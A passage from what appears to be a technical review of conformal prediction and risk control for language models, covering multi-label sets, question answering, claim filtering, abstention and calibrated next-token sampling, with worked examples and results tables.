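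When every text has exactly one true label, the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction. The loss is 0 if the set contains the label and 1 if it does not, so the expected loss is the probability of a miss. If m calibration texts are misses, the rule requires (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, so at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the calibration labels must be in their sets. This gives the usual threshold. With the nine comments from the first worked example and α = 0.2, the rule allows one miss, so the threshold is again the eighth score, 0.62.

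Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the multi-label version on photographs containing 80 kinds of object. They calibrated it on 4,000 images, tested it on 1,000, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits. With the limit on missed objects set at 10%, the average share missed was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The method has only one number to calibrate, so it should work as easily with 80 topics as with 80 objects. The size of the sets would depend on the text classifier.

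The guarantee allows the misses to be very uneven. An average loss of 10% could mean that the predicted sets miss a tenth of the labels for every text, or all of the labels for a tenth of the texts. A label that occurs in 1% of texts adds at most one percentage point to the average loss, so the sets can omit it every time and still meet the guarantee. Users who want every true label can set the loss to 1 whenever any label is missing. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (2024) describes a guarantee of this kind, that the predicted set contains all the true labels with high probability. The sets are larger, because missing one label out of ten now counts as a complete miss.

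The formula would divide by zero for texts without any labels. Campos and colleagues exclude these texts from the definition. If they were given a loss of zero instead, a system that never returned any label could meet the limit on a forum where few comments are abusive. It is safer to calibrate only on comments with at least one label. The guarantee then applies to such comments, which are the ones that matter here.

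### When a larger set can be worse

Limiting missed labels does not limit wrong ones, and a set of all labels has a loss of zero because it misses none. A user might instead want to limit the share of labels in the set that are wrong. This loss is not monotone, because it can rise or fall as labels are added. If the correct labels are "politics" and "economy", the share is zero for the set {politics}, rises to a half when "sport" is added, and falls to a third when "economy" is added too.

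Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum for such losses. They fix this by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but can make the method very cautious if the original loss rises and falls a lot.

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* extends the guarantees to more general algorithms and uses them, among other things, to limit the share of false discoveries when a program outlines tumours. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* includes a multi-label test on artificial data with a loss limit of 0.15. The ordinary rule exceeded the limit. The new method had an average loss of 0.128, stayed below the limit in all 400 repetitions and produced the smallest sets. The researchers designed the data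 to make the ordinary rule fail, so it remains unclear how often that would happen with real texts.

Medical coding, the assignment of standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's record, combines most of these difficulties. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (2023) uses it as an example of a task where the set should include as many true diagnoses as possible while limiting the number of wrong ones. The methods developed for names and molecules address the limit on wrong diagnoses. But coding systems contain thousands of codes, many of them rare, so a hospital would struggle to collect enough calibration records for a separate guarantee on each code. Related codes also tend to occur together, and the exact searches for combinations have so far handled 130 labels in real data. Researchers still seem to use medical coding more as a motivating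 example than as a tested application.

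## Multiple-choice and free-text answers

More than half of the conformal studies of large language models involve answering questions. A multiple-choice question is an ordinary classification task, with the options as labels. A free-text answer has no list of labels to choose from, so researchers calibrate decisions such as when to stop sampling answers, which claims to delete, or when to give no answer.

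### Multiple choice

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model computes a probability for each answer letter as its next token. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, have the same form as a classifier's output. The plain score and the usual threshold then produce a set of options.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using exam-style questions from MMLU with four options each. Ashby and colleagues report average coverage of 92.3% across 16 subjects, but the sets excluded very little. They held 3.28 of the four options on average, while random sets would need about 3.7 to reach the same coverage. When Ashby and colleagues grouped the sets by size, coverage in the worst group was only 60%.

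People usually want one answer, so the SOCOP method uses a score that favours single-option sets. On MMLU, with Llama 3.1 8B and a 95% coverage target, 58.7% of SOCOP's sets still held more than one option, compared with 64.4% for CPL, a method that minimises average set size.

A more accurate model does not necessarily give smaller sets, because accuracy depends only on the top option. Suppose that, on four-option questions, one model ranks the right option first for 80% of questions and second for the rest, so its top two always include the right one. Another model ranks it first for 85% and last for the rest. To reach 95% coverage, the second model may need all four options for many questions. Ashby and colleagues note that better performance does not always bring smaller sets among models that answer questions about images. They also cite a comparison of 15 chat models that found no significant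 link between accuracy and calibration error.

Kumar and colleagues calibrated each subject separately. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead used one threshold for all 16 subjects with Llama 2 7B. Coverage was on target overall, but too high in professional medicine and too low in clinical knowledge. Their adaptive method predicts a typical threshold for each question and divides the scores by it before calibration. This brought coverage closer to the target in each subject.

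If new questions come from a subject outside the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies. Weighted calibration can help, but a question unlike any in the calibration set can receive most of the weight, and the prediction set then includes every option. The DS-CP method replaces the new question's weight with an amount that depends only on the calibration data. This gives up the exact guarantee, but coverage on MMLU was about 92% with a 90% target.

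### Sets of sampled answers

With free text, a program cannot score every possible answer. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling process instead. Ashby and colleagues describe this as the first conformal method for free text. It works as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score, such as the probability the model gave it, is too low.
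3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
4. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If not, return to step 1.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a threshold, and the thresholds interact. Ordinary conformal risk control cannot easily handle this, because it tunes a single number and needs a loss that moves in only one direction. Quach and colleagues use learn-then-test, which treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test:

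1. List the combinations to try before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each combination, count the calibration questions, m out of n, whose sets contain no acceptable answer.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true miss rate is above the limit ε. The p-value is P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m).
4. Keep the combinations whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides δ, the accepted risk of a wrong guarantee, by the number of combinations.
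5. Among these, choose the combination with the best balance between small sets and few samples.

Suppose there are 100 calibration questions and ten combinations, with ε = 30% and δ = 5%. A combination then passes if its p-value is at most 0.5%. Missing 18 questions gives a p-value of 0.45%, and missing 19 gives 0.89%. A user who accepts 30% misses therefore needs a combination that missed at most 18% in calibration. With 1,000 questions, the limit would rise to about 26%.

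The miss rate on new questions is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. This guarantee suits a user with only one calibration set, because ordinary coverage is an average over many such sets. If no combination passes, the system returns no answer to any question.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on radiology reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. Ashby and colleagues report 70.1% coverage on TriviaQA against a 70% target, with an average of 1.12 answers per set. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, coverage was about five points above the same target. A system that misses three in ten questions would be of little use in medicine or law. The value of the guarantee also depends on how well an automatic check decides which answers are acceptable.

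### When no sample is right

If the model never samples a correct answer, no threshold can put one in the set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate how often this happens and treat that rate as the lowest possible error level.

Suppose a model answers 99 calibration questions 20 times each, and for 12 of them all 20 answers are wrong. Even a prediction set containing all 20 answers misses the correct one for those 12 questions. Conformal risk control adds one possible miss for the new question, so the lowest error level it can guarantee is (12 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 13%. A user who wants 90% coverage needs a better model or more answers per question. Li and colleagues omit the added miss from their formula for this minimum, but with their 2,000 calibration questions the difference is only 0.05 percentage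 points.

The study tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six collections of questions, including trivia, medicine and finance. Coverage generally met the target when the error level was above the minimum and fell short below it. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns. An answer counted as right if a similarity model scored it at least 0.7 against the reference answer. Stricter cut-offs generally raised the minimum, so the guarantee depends partly on how the user defines a right answer.

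Some earlier methods assume that the model's samples always include a correct answer. COPU adds the correct answer to the candidates when the model fails to sample it. This is possible with test data, where the answer is known, but not when a real system gets a new question. COPU's small prediction sets on TriviaQA are therefore better evidence of how well it ranks answers than of the coverage a user would get.

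Two other methods deal with the problem directly. TRON sets one limit on how often sampling fails to find a correct answer and another on how often filtering then removes it. If both limits are 10%, the combined limit is 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. CPQ estimates the probability of answers the model has not yet produced and uses that estimate to decide whether to keep sampling. A standard estimate is the share of samples whose answer has appeared only once. If 20 samples include three such answers, the estimate is 3/20, or 15%.

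### Thresholds for hard and easy questions

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) give each question its own threshold. A separate model, the verifier, scores each sampled answer, with lower scores for better answers, and the prediction set keeps the answers that score at or below the threshold. For each calibration question, the method records the lowest score of any correct answer, which is the lowest threshold that would put a correct answer in the set. It then learns how these recorded scores vary with features of the question, such as its average verifier score, and sets higher thresholds for harder questions.

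The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with an 80% target. Ye and colleagues divided the questions into two groups, and the third column gives the lower of the two groups' coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worse group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of top answers | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 |
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| Learned thresholds, no conformal correction | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
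| Conformal thresholds, full sets | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |
| Conformal thresholds, shortened sets | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |

With full sets, the method raised coverage in the worse group by 11 points over a single threshold, though it made the sets slightly larger. Learned thresholds without the conformal correction did just as well in that group, so most of the gain came from adapting the threshold to the question. The shortened sets leave out accepted answers that the model sampled after the best one. The coverage theorem does not apply to these sets, and their coverage was almost four points below the target.

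On GSM8K, with a 95% target and five samples per question, a single threshold kept 4.73 answers on average and covered 95.1% of questions, while keeping only the top answer covered 96.4%. The verifier may rank answers to the same question well but give scores that are hard to compare between questions. Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups was 86.5% with the top answer alone and 88.8% with the full sets with conformal thresholds. Those sets averaged 4.59 answers, and few users would read about four more answers for that gain.

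### Scores without token probabilities

Some companies do not let users see the probabilities behind a model's answers. Users can instead put the same question to the model several times and count how often each answer appears. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take 9,604 samples, so the LofreeCP method uses these counts only to rank answers. Because many answers have the same count, LofreeCP also uses how varied the answers to the question are and how close each is in meaning to the most common one. ConU groups answers by meaning before counting them, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer.

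Ashby and colleagues found that, on average, methods without access to token probabilities or other internal data came closer to the target coverage and gave smaller sets than methods with it, although they exceeded the target by slightly more. They had expected the methods without access to do worse. As possible reasons, they suggest that token probabilities are often overconfident and that agreement between samples may reflect the meaning of an answer better than the probability of its exact wording.

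They warn that their results tables are only a guide, because the studies differ in models, data splits, sampling temperature and calibration set size. For this comparison they applied stricter criteria, selecting results with matching datasets, tasks and target coverage. The models and calibration sets could still differ, which could explain part of the gap.

SCOPE-Gen produced slightly smaller sets with token probabilities (1.20 answers) than without them (1.26). LofreeCP and ConU also assume that at least one sampled answer is right. If a test leaves out questions where this is false, the remaining questions are easier and the sets look smaller. The review is good evidence that methods without token probabilities can be competitive, but weaker evidence that they are better.

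### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer may contain twenty correct statements and two false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims until the rest are all correct at a chosen rate:

1. Split each calibration answer into short claims that can be checked separately.
2. Give each claim a confidence score and check whether it is true.
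3. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

The remaining claims are all true exactly when the highest score among the false claims is at or below the threshold, so the coverage theorem applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a new answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, of which only the one at 0.70 is false. The method keeps the first two claims and deletes the other two, including the true claim at 0.40.

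An answer with no claims left also counts as fully correct, so the method could meet any target by deleting every claim. The share of claims it keeps therefore matters as much as coverage.

A single threshold can also give very uneven coverage across topics. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) calibrate over groups that the user defines in advance and also train the claim scores. The adaptive method of Rubashevskii and colleagues does not need predefined groups. It uses a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from a numerical representation of the question, then calibrates the ratio between the actual and predicted thresholds on separate data.

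Rubashevskii and colleagues compared these methods on eight topics, including biographies, cities and films, with 300 answers per topic. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B with an 80% target. The last column shows the average across the eight topics.

| Method | Needs topic labels? | Coverage across topics | Average gap from 80%, in points | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | No | 65.1–87.7% | 6.45 | 17.0% |
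| Adaptive | No | 77.7–81.4% | 0.85 | 17.6% |
| Separate threshold per topic | Yes | 79.3–81.0% | 0.50 | 17.7% |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 81.2–82.8% | 2.12 | 11.4% |

The adaptive method made coverage much more even without deleting more claims, but its coverage within each topic varied more between random data splits. The figures for Cherian and colleagues come from a rival team's experiment, so different groups or features might have given better results.

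All four methods deleted more than 80% of the claims. The single threshold and the adaptive method each removed about 81% of the true claims. Only about 14% of Gemma's claims were false, an estimate based on how well a random ranking found them. But a single false claim makes the whole answer incorrect. If an answer has 25 claims, each with an 86% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, only about 2% of answers are entirely correct. Raising that to 80% requires many deletions unless the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones very well.

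The guarantee also depends on who checks the claims. GPT-4o checked them here, with an F1 score of 0.898 against a human check of 40 claims. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a true claim false, which probably made the filter stricter than necessary.

### Keeping the important sentences

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to avoid losing important content. The summaries consist of sentences from the original document. The user chooses α and β, and at least a fraction 1 − α of the summaries keep at least a fraction β of the important sentences.

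A model scores the importance of each sentence. For each of the n calibration documents, the method finds the highest cut-off that keeps enough important sentences. It then uses the ⌊α(n+1)⌋-th smallest of these cut-offs for new documents. With 100 calibration documents and α = 0.2, this is the 20th smallest.

Coverage matched the theory, but the summaries were long. With α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method removed 37% of the sentences in company earnings calls, where only 10% were important. It removed 49% in Chinese customer-service conversations, where 27% were important.

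Another language model can rewrite the selected sentences into a shorter text, but the guarantee does not cover the rewritten version. Selecting sentences and then rewriting them still worked better than asking a model to summarise the original and keep a given share of the important content. Summaries produced by the direct request reached that share in only 55–70% of the earnings-call cases, below the 80% target.

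### Limiting errors among the answers given

A system that gives either one answer or none needs a different guarantee from coverage. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions, answers 500 and gets 50 wrong. The wrong answers are 5% of all questions but 10% of the answers that users see. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the second figure:

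R(t) = P(wrong | U ≤ t)

Here U is the uncertainty of an answer, and the system answers only if U is at most t. In the experiments, U measured how much ten sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning.

For each possible threshold t, the method counts the calibration answers it would accept and how many of these are wrong. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate and chooses the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit α. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that it cannot guarantee this limit.

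Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers and 12 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. At 95% confidence, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the error rate is about 9.5%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit. It would fail under the simpler Hoeffding bound, which is 14.7%. Both bounds apply to one threshold chosen in advance, and testing several requires a correction.

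Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The table shows results for three of the models on TriviaQA, using the exact bound and averaged over random data splits.

| Model | Error if it answers everything | 5% limit: answered, error | 10% limit: answered, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8%, 3.8% | 51.7%, 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6%, 4.2% | 93.7%, 9.0% |
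| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1%, 4.0% | 99.9%, 8.8% |

Qwen2.5 14B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but it answered fewer questions under the 5% limit. Its uncertainty scores were probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 3B, 34 of the 100 splits had no threshold that met the 5% limit, and the averages exclude those splits.

Such averages can make a strict limit look easier to meet than it is. They can also exceed the limit, because splits with a usable threshold may have unusually favourable calibration data. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit, Vicuna 13B had a usable threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and its average error in those was 5.5%.

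The proof requires thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for how many are tested. The published algorithm instead tests every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a threshold, without this correction, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. Almost all the average error rates were still below their limits, which suggests that this mattered little in practice.

The definition of a right answer may matter more. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, and by this measure Llama 3.1 8B was right on 88.5% of questions. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's top answer was right on only 73.4%. The models and test procedures differ, but the gap suggests that the similarity test may accept some wrong answers. If so, a 5% limit would allow more than 5% of the answers to be wrong.

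## Sets of possible next tokens during text generation

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The vocabulary is a fixed, though very long, list of labels, so conformal prediction can in principle build a prediction set at every step. Most sampling rules already limit the choice to a set of likely tokens, but they don't guarantee what that set contains.

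### Nucleus sampling

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, adds tokens to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen value p, often 0.9. It rescales the probabilities in this set, the nucleus, to add up to one and draws the next token from them. This excludes thousands of very unlikely tokens that are together probable enough to derail a text occasionally. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems and notes that the size of the nucleus varies with the context. It may hold one or two tokens when the model is confident and many when it is not.

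Suppose a model has to continue "She poured the coffee into the". The table gives invented probabilities and the words that a large group of writers might choose.

| Next word | Model's probability | Running total | Writers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.55 | 0.55 | 45% |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| sink | 0.08 | 0.88 | 8% |
| pot | 0.05 | 0.93 | 5% |
| thermos | 0.04 | 0.97 | 12% |
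| all others | 0.03 | 1.00 | 10% |

With p = 0.9, the nucleus contains the first four words. They account for 93% of the model's probability but only 78% of the writers' choices, because the model gives too little probability to "thermos" and the rarer words. To cover 90% of the writers' choices, the set would also need "thermos", which raises its total probability under the model to 0.97.

The running total is the same cumulative score that adaptive prediction sets use, so a nucleus is an adaptive prediction set with a hand-picked threshold. Calibration can replace that threshold with a measured one.

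### Calibrating the nucleus

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, did this for OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which gave 245,923 next-token distributions. They expected the right threshold to depend on the model's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy:

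H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the calibration positions by entropy and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
2. At each position, compute the cumulative score of the token that the writer actually used.
3. Find the usual conformal threshold within each group.
4. During generation, compute the entropy at each step and use the threshold of the matching group in place of p.

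The threshold was higher than the target in every entropy group, and also when they calibrated all positions together. They concluded that OPT is overconfident, especially when its entropy is low. This overconfidence was notable when the correct token was a function word such as "the" or "of", because the models concentrated their probability on too few of these words. Increasing model size did not help, as larger models needed slightly higher thresholds than smaller ones.

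A high threshold is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the score includes the right token's own probability. Suppose a model correctly gives one token a 95% chance and another 5%. The score is either 0.95 or 1.00, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.95 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The effect is strongest at low entropy, where Ravfogel and colleagues found the most overconfidence. It could also explain part of the trend with model size, if larger models assign more probability to their top token.

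Counting how often the nucleus contains the writer's token avoids most of this problem. Using p = 0.9 on web text, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, found 89.1% coverage for OPT with 350 million parameters and 89.5% with 1.3 billion. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, tested five other open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B. The nucleus held 92% of the probability on average and missed 8.8% of the human tokens, while a calibrated model would miss about 8%. Overconfidence therefore seems small on average, although large errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

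Calibration made little difference to the generated text. Ravfogel and colleagues had the 350-million-parameter model continue 1,000 web texts. On MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely machine text resembles human text overall, the calibrated version scored 0.933 and the ordinary nucleus 0.920. On BERTScore, which compares each continuation with the original, the calibrated version scored 0.840 and the ordinary nucleus 0.843.

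### Why generated text breaks exchangeability

The calibration contexts are all human writing, but during generation the context increasingly consists of tokens the model picked. An odd choice at token 20 affects every later distribution, and the calibration set may contain nothing like the resulting text.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend ordinary calibration in two ways. First, they argue that words far apart in a text are nearly independent. For such sequences, earlier work guarantees coverage of 1 − α − η, where η depends on how fast the dependence fades and is hard to know. Second, they calibrated on a single random token per sentence and got similar thresholds. Both defences address dependence between words in human text, but not the change from human contexts to machine-written ones.

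That change probably matters more as the output gets longer. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), earlier work had found that entropy per step rises and quality falls as generation continues. In the paper's own measurements, on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

Researchers also cannot measure coverage directly in freely generated text, because there is no true next token to compare with. They instead feed the model human-written text, one token at a time, and check whether each set contains the next token. Good coverage in this test is only weak evidence that the sets would be reliable after the model has generated 200 tokens of its own.

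### Weighted calibration

Weighted calibration, from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, gives each calibration example a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that should resemble the new one. After rescaling,

w̃_i = w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j),

the threshold q̂ is the smallest value for which the examples with scores at or below q̂ have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If no value qualifies, the threshold is infinite. Coverage then satisfies

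P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i d_TV(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the swap leaves the distribution unchanged and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. For exchangeable data every distance is 0, so the usual guarantee holds with fixed weights.

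Suppose 49 calibration contexts are close to the new one, at a distance of 0.02 each, and 500 others are at a distance of 0.5. With equal weights, the weighted sum of distances is (49 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.5)/550, or about 0.46, so a 90% target guarantees only 44% coverage. With a weight of 1 for the close contexts and 0 for the rest, the sum is 0.98/50, or about 0.02, and the guarantee is 88%. However, the threshold is then less stable because it is based on only 49 examples. If every weight were 0, the sum would be 0, but the set would contain the whole vocabulary.

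In practice, nobody knows these distances, because each one compares two distributions over entire sequences of data and the researcher has only one sequence. Calculating them for text would require knowing the probability of every context and continuation, which the language model only estimates. A tighter version of the bound compares only the distributions of the scores, but those are also unknown. Barber and colleagues advise using the method where prior knowledge suggests which examples are similar. When they gave recent examples more weight in a test on Australian electricity data that drifted over time, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a 90% target.

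### Calibrating on similar contexts

Electricity data can be ordered by time, but text needs another measure of similarity. Ulmer and colleagues use the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the context and that the model uses to predict the next token.

1. Run the model on human calibration texts. At every position, store the hidden state and the cumulative score of the true next token.
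2. At each step of generation, find the 100 stored states closest to the current one.
3. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance from the current state and τ controls how fast the weights fall.
4. Compute the weighted threshold from the neighbours' scores.
5. Build the prediction set with that threshold and sample the next token from it.

Every token thus gets its own threshold. However, the theorem requires weights fixed in advance, and the method's weights depend on the data, as Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge. Barber and colleagues outline a version of the bound for random weights, but its distances are no easier to estimate. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

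The tests used M2M100, a multilingual model, for translation and OPT for ordinary text. The OPT models were calibrated on Wikipedia and tested on web text. The table shows coverage against a 90% target, followed by the average set size as a share of the vocabulary. The results for neighbours use the squared distance in step 3.

| Task and model size | Plain nucleus | Entropy groups | Neighbours |
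|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 400M | 92.1%, 48% | 99.5%, 94% | 83.3%, 17% |
| German–English, 1.2B | 83.4%, 38% | 99.9%, 99% | 88.7%, 25% |
| Japanese–English, 400M | 92.6%, 54% | 99.5%, 96% | 84.7%, 18% |
| Japanese–English, 1.2B | 79.6%, 42% | 100.0%, 99% | 89.0%, 30% |
| Web text, OPT 350M | 89.1%, 5% | 99.1%, 90% | 94.3%, 17% |
| Web text, OPT 1.3B | 89.5%, 5% | 99.1%, 88% | 95.4%, 20% |

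In translation, the neighbour-based method gave much smaller sets than the other methods, but its coverage fell short of the target in every case. Changing τ did not fix this without making the sets useless. On web text, its coverage exceeded the target, with sets three to four times as large as the plain nucleus. When Ulmer and colleagues grouped the sets by size, coverage varied less between groups than with the plain nucleus. For German with the larger model, the worst group had 72% coverage, compared with 0% for the nucleus.

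The results for entropy groups look odd because a standard conformal threshold should give close to 90% coverage on similar data, but here coverage is 99% and the sets contain nearly the whole vocabulary. Tied scores near 1.00, or a small difference in how the sets treat the last token, could explain this, so the comparison is weak evidence against the earlier method.

All of these sets are, on average, far too large for a person to read. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 17% is more than 8,000. Ulmer and colleagues suggest offering the sets to translators as possible next words. Many sets may be small despite the high average, since large ones were less common with this method, but a translator would still need a much shorter list.

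The method did adapt when Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the model's internal states. On web text, the plain nucleus lost coverage, while the neighbour sets grew and kept coverage near the target. In translation, though, set size tended to fall slightly as the model's entropy rose. They take this as a sign that the neighbours add information beyond the model's own probabilities. It also means a small set does not imply a confident model.

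Text quality hardly changed. For German with the smaller model, the neighbour method scored 27.65 and nucleus sampling 27.63 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The translation test could not have shown much difference, because all the sampling methods used a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a token half as likely as the top token becomes about a thousand times less likely, so the model nearly always picks the top token whatever else the set contains. On web text, MAUVE was 0.92 for the neighbour method and 0.91 for nucleus sampling with both OPT models, a difference within the variation between runs.

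### From one token to a whole output

A coverage guarantee for each token gives little assurance about a long text as a whole, because the chance of at least one miss grows with length, as it does across the tags of a sentence. If each set has a 90% chance of containing the true token and misses are independent, every set in a 50-token output contains the true token only about 0.5% of the time.

*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) uses beam search to build sets of complete sequences. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, say five, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the five most probable results. It outperformed all the sampling methods in the translation tests above, but it does not guarantee that the right sequence is among the five.

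The simplest remedy is to calibrate only on examples whose right answer is in the beam, then drop the final sequences that score below the threshold. The remaining set cannot contain the right answer more often than the beam does, which was 64% of the time when a model predicted the products of chemical reactions with a beam of five.

The other version lets the beam grow and shrink:

1. Score the first token of every true calibration sequence. Use the score at the lowest α share as the threshold, and remove the sequences at or below it.
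2. Score the first two tokens of the remaining sequences, set the next threshold in the same way, and continue up to a maximum length L.
3. For a new input, keep every partial sequence that reaches the threshold at each step.

With 999 calibration sequences and α = 0.01, the procedure removes 10 sequences at the first step and 9 at the second. Coverage after two steps is therefore 1 − 19/1,000, or 98.1%. After L steps, coverage is at least (1 − α)^L. This bound does not require tokens to be independent, because the procedure calibrates on whole sequences.

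Deutschmann and colleagues tested the growing beam on sums of two integers, with at most 5 output tokens, and on chemical reactions, with at most 50.

| Task | Confidence per step | Guaranteed for the sequence | Measured | Sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Sums | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

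The method achieves the promised coverage, and for reactions it can exceed the coverage of a fixed beam of five. But raising coverage from 69% to 81% increased the average beam from 4 sequences to 47, and a significant share of the beams held more than 100. Both tasks have exactly one right output. Deutschmann and colleagues say their methods suit such tasks better than open-ended writing, where the chance of reproducing a particular person's paragraph is close to zero.

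### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*CoVeR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the decline with length. It groups tokens whose scores have similar distributions and gives each group its own threshold at each step, so that rare tokens do not have to meet a threshold set by common ones. It chooses all the thresholds together, requiring that a share 1 − α of whole calibration sequences pass every step.

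They describe the resulting coverage as independent of length, but this is true only with unlimited data. Their bound adds an error term for every combination of step and group. With 50 steps, five groups and a 5% risk of failure shared among the 250 combinations, one part of the error is about 7,200/N, where N is the number of calibration sequences. Reducing that part to five percentage points takes about 144,000 sequences. The September 2025 paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether the method does better in practice than its bound guarantees.

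Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, focus instead on making the sets smaller. They used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, to predict the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. Ordinary adaptive sets averaged 847 tokens. Removing control tokens and tokens that never received noticeable probability reduced the average to 142, and sharpening the probabilities with a temperature of 0.1 reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

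Another team needs to replicate these figures. When Kotla and Kotla applied the temperature without removing tokens, coverage was 76.4%. Calibration should bring coverage to about 90% for any fixed score, and with 3,000 calibration examples, chance can't explain an error of that size. The code must therefore differ from the procedure in the paper, which casts doubt on the 4.3 figure as well. The test also covers only one token after a human-written question, not continued generation.

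Neither method has been tested on a model in current use. Gemma-2B dates from early 2024, and the newest models in the tests of plain nuclei came out only a few months later. Both methods also need full next-token distributions, which most providers of closed models do not release. Some newer work with "token" in the title addresses a different task. *TECP* (2025), for example, uses token entropy to build sets of whole sampled answers.

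### Is the writer's next word the right target?

As in the infilling test on the Brown Corpus, these methods all count a set as correct only if it contains the token that one person wrote. In the coffee example, a set with "cup" and "mug" is a miss if the writer chose "thermos". Models also tend to give the words people choose too little probability. When *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) compared GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia with people who filled in the next word, most of the models' probabilities for those words were far too low, often by several orders of magnitude.

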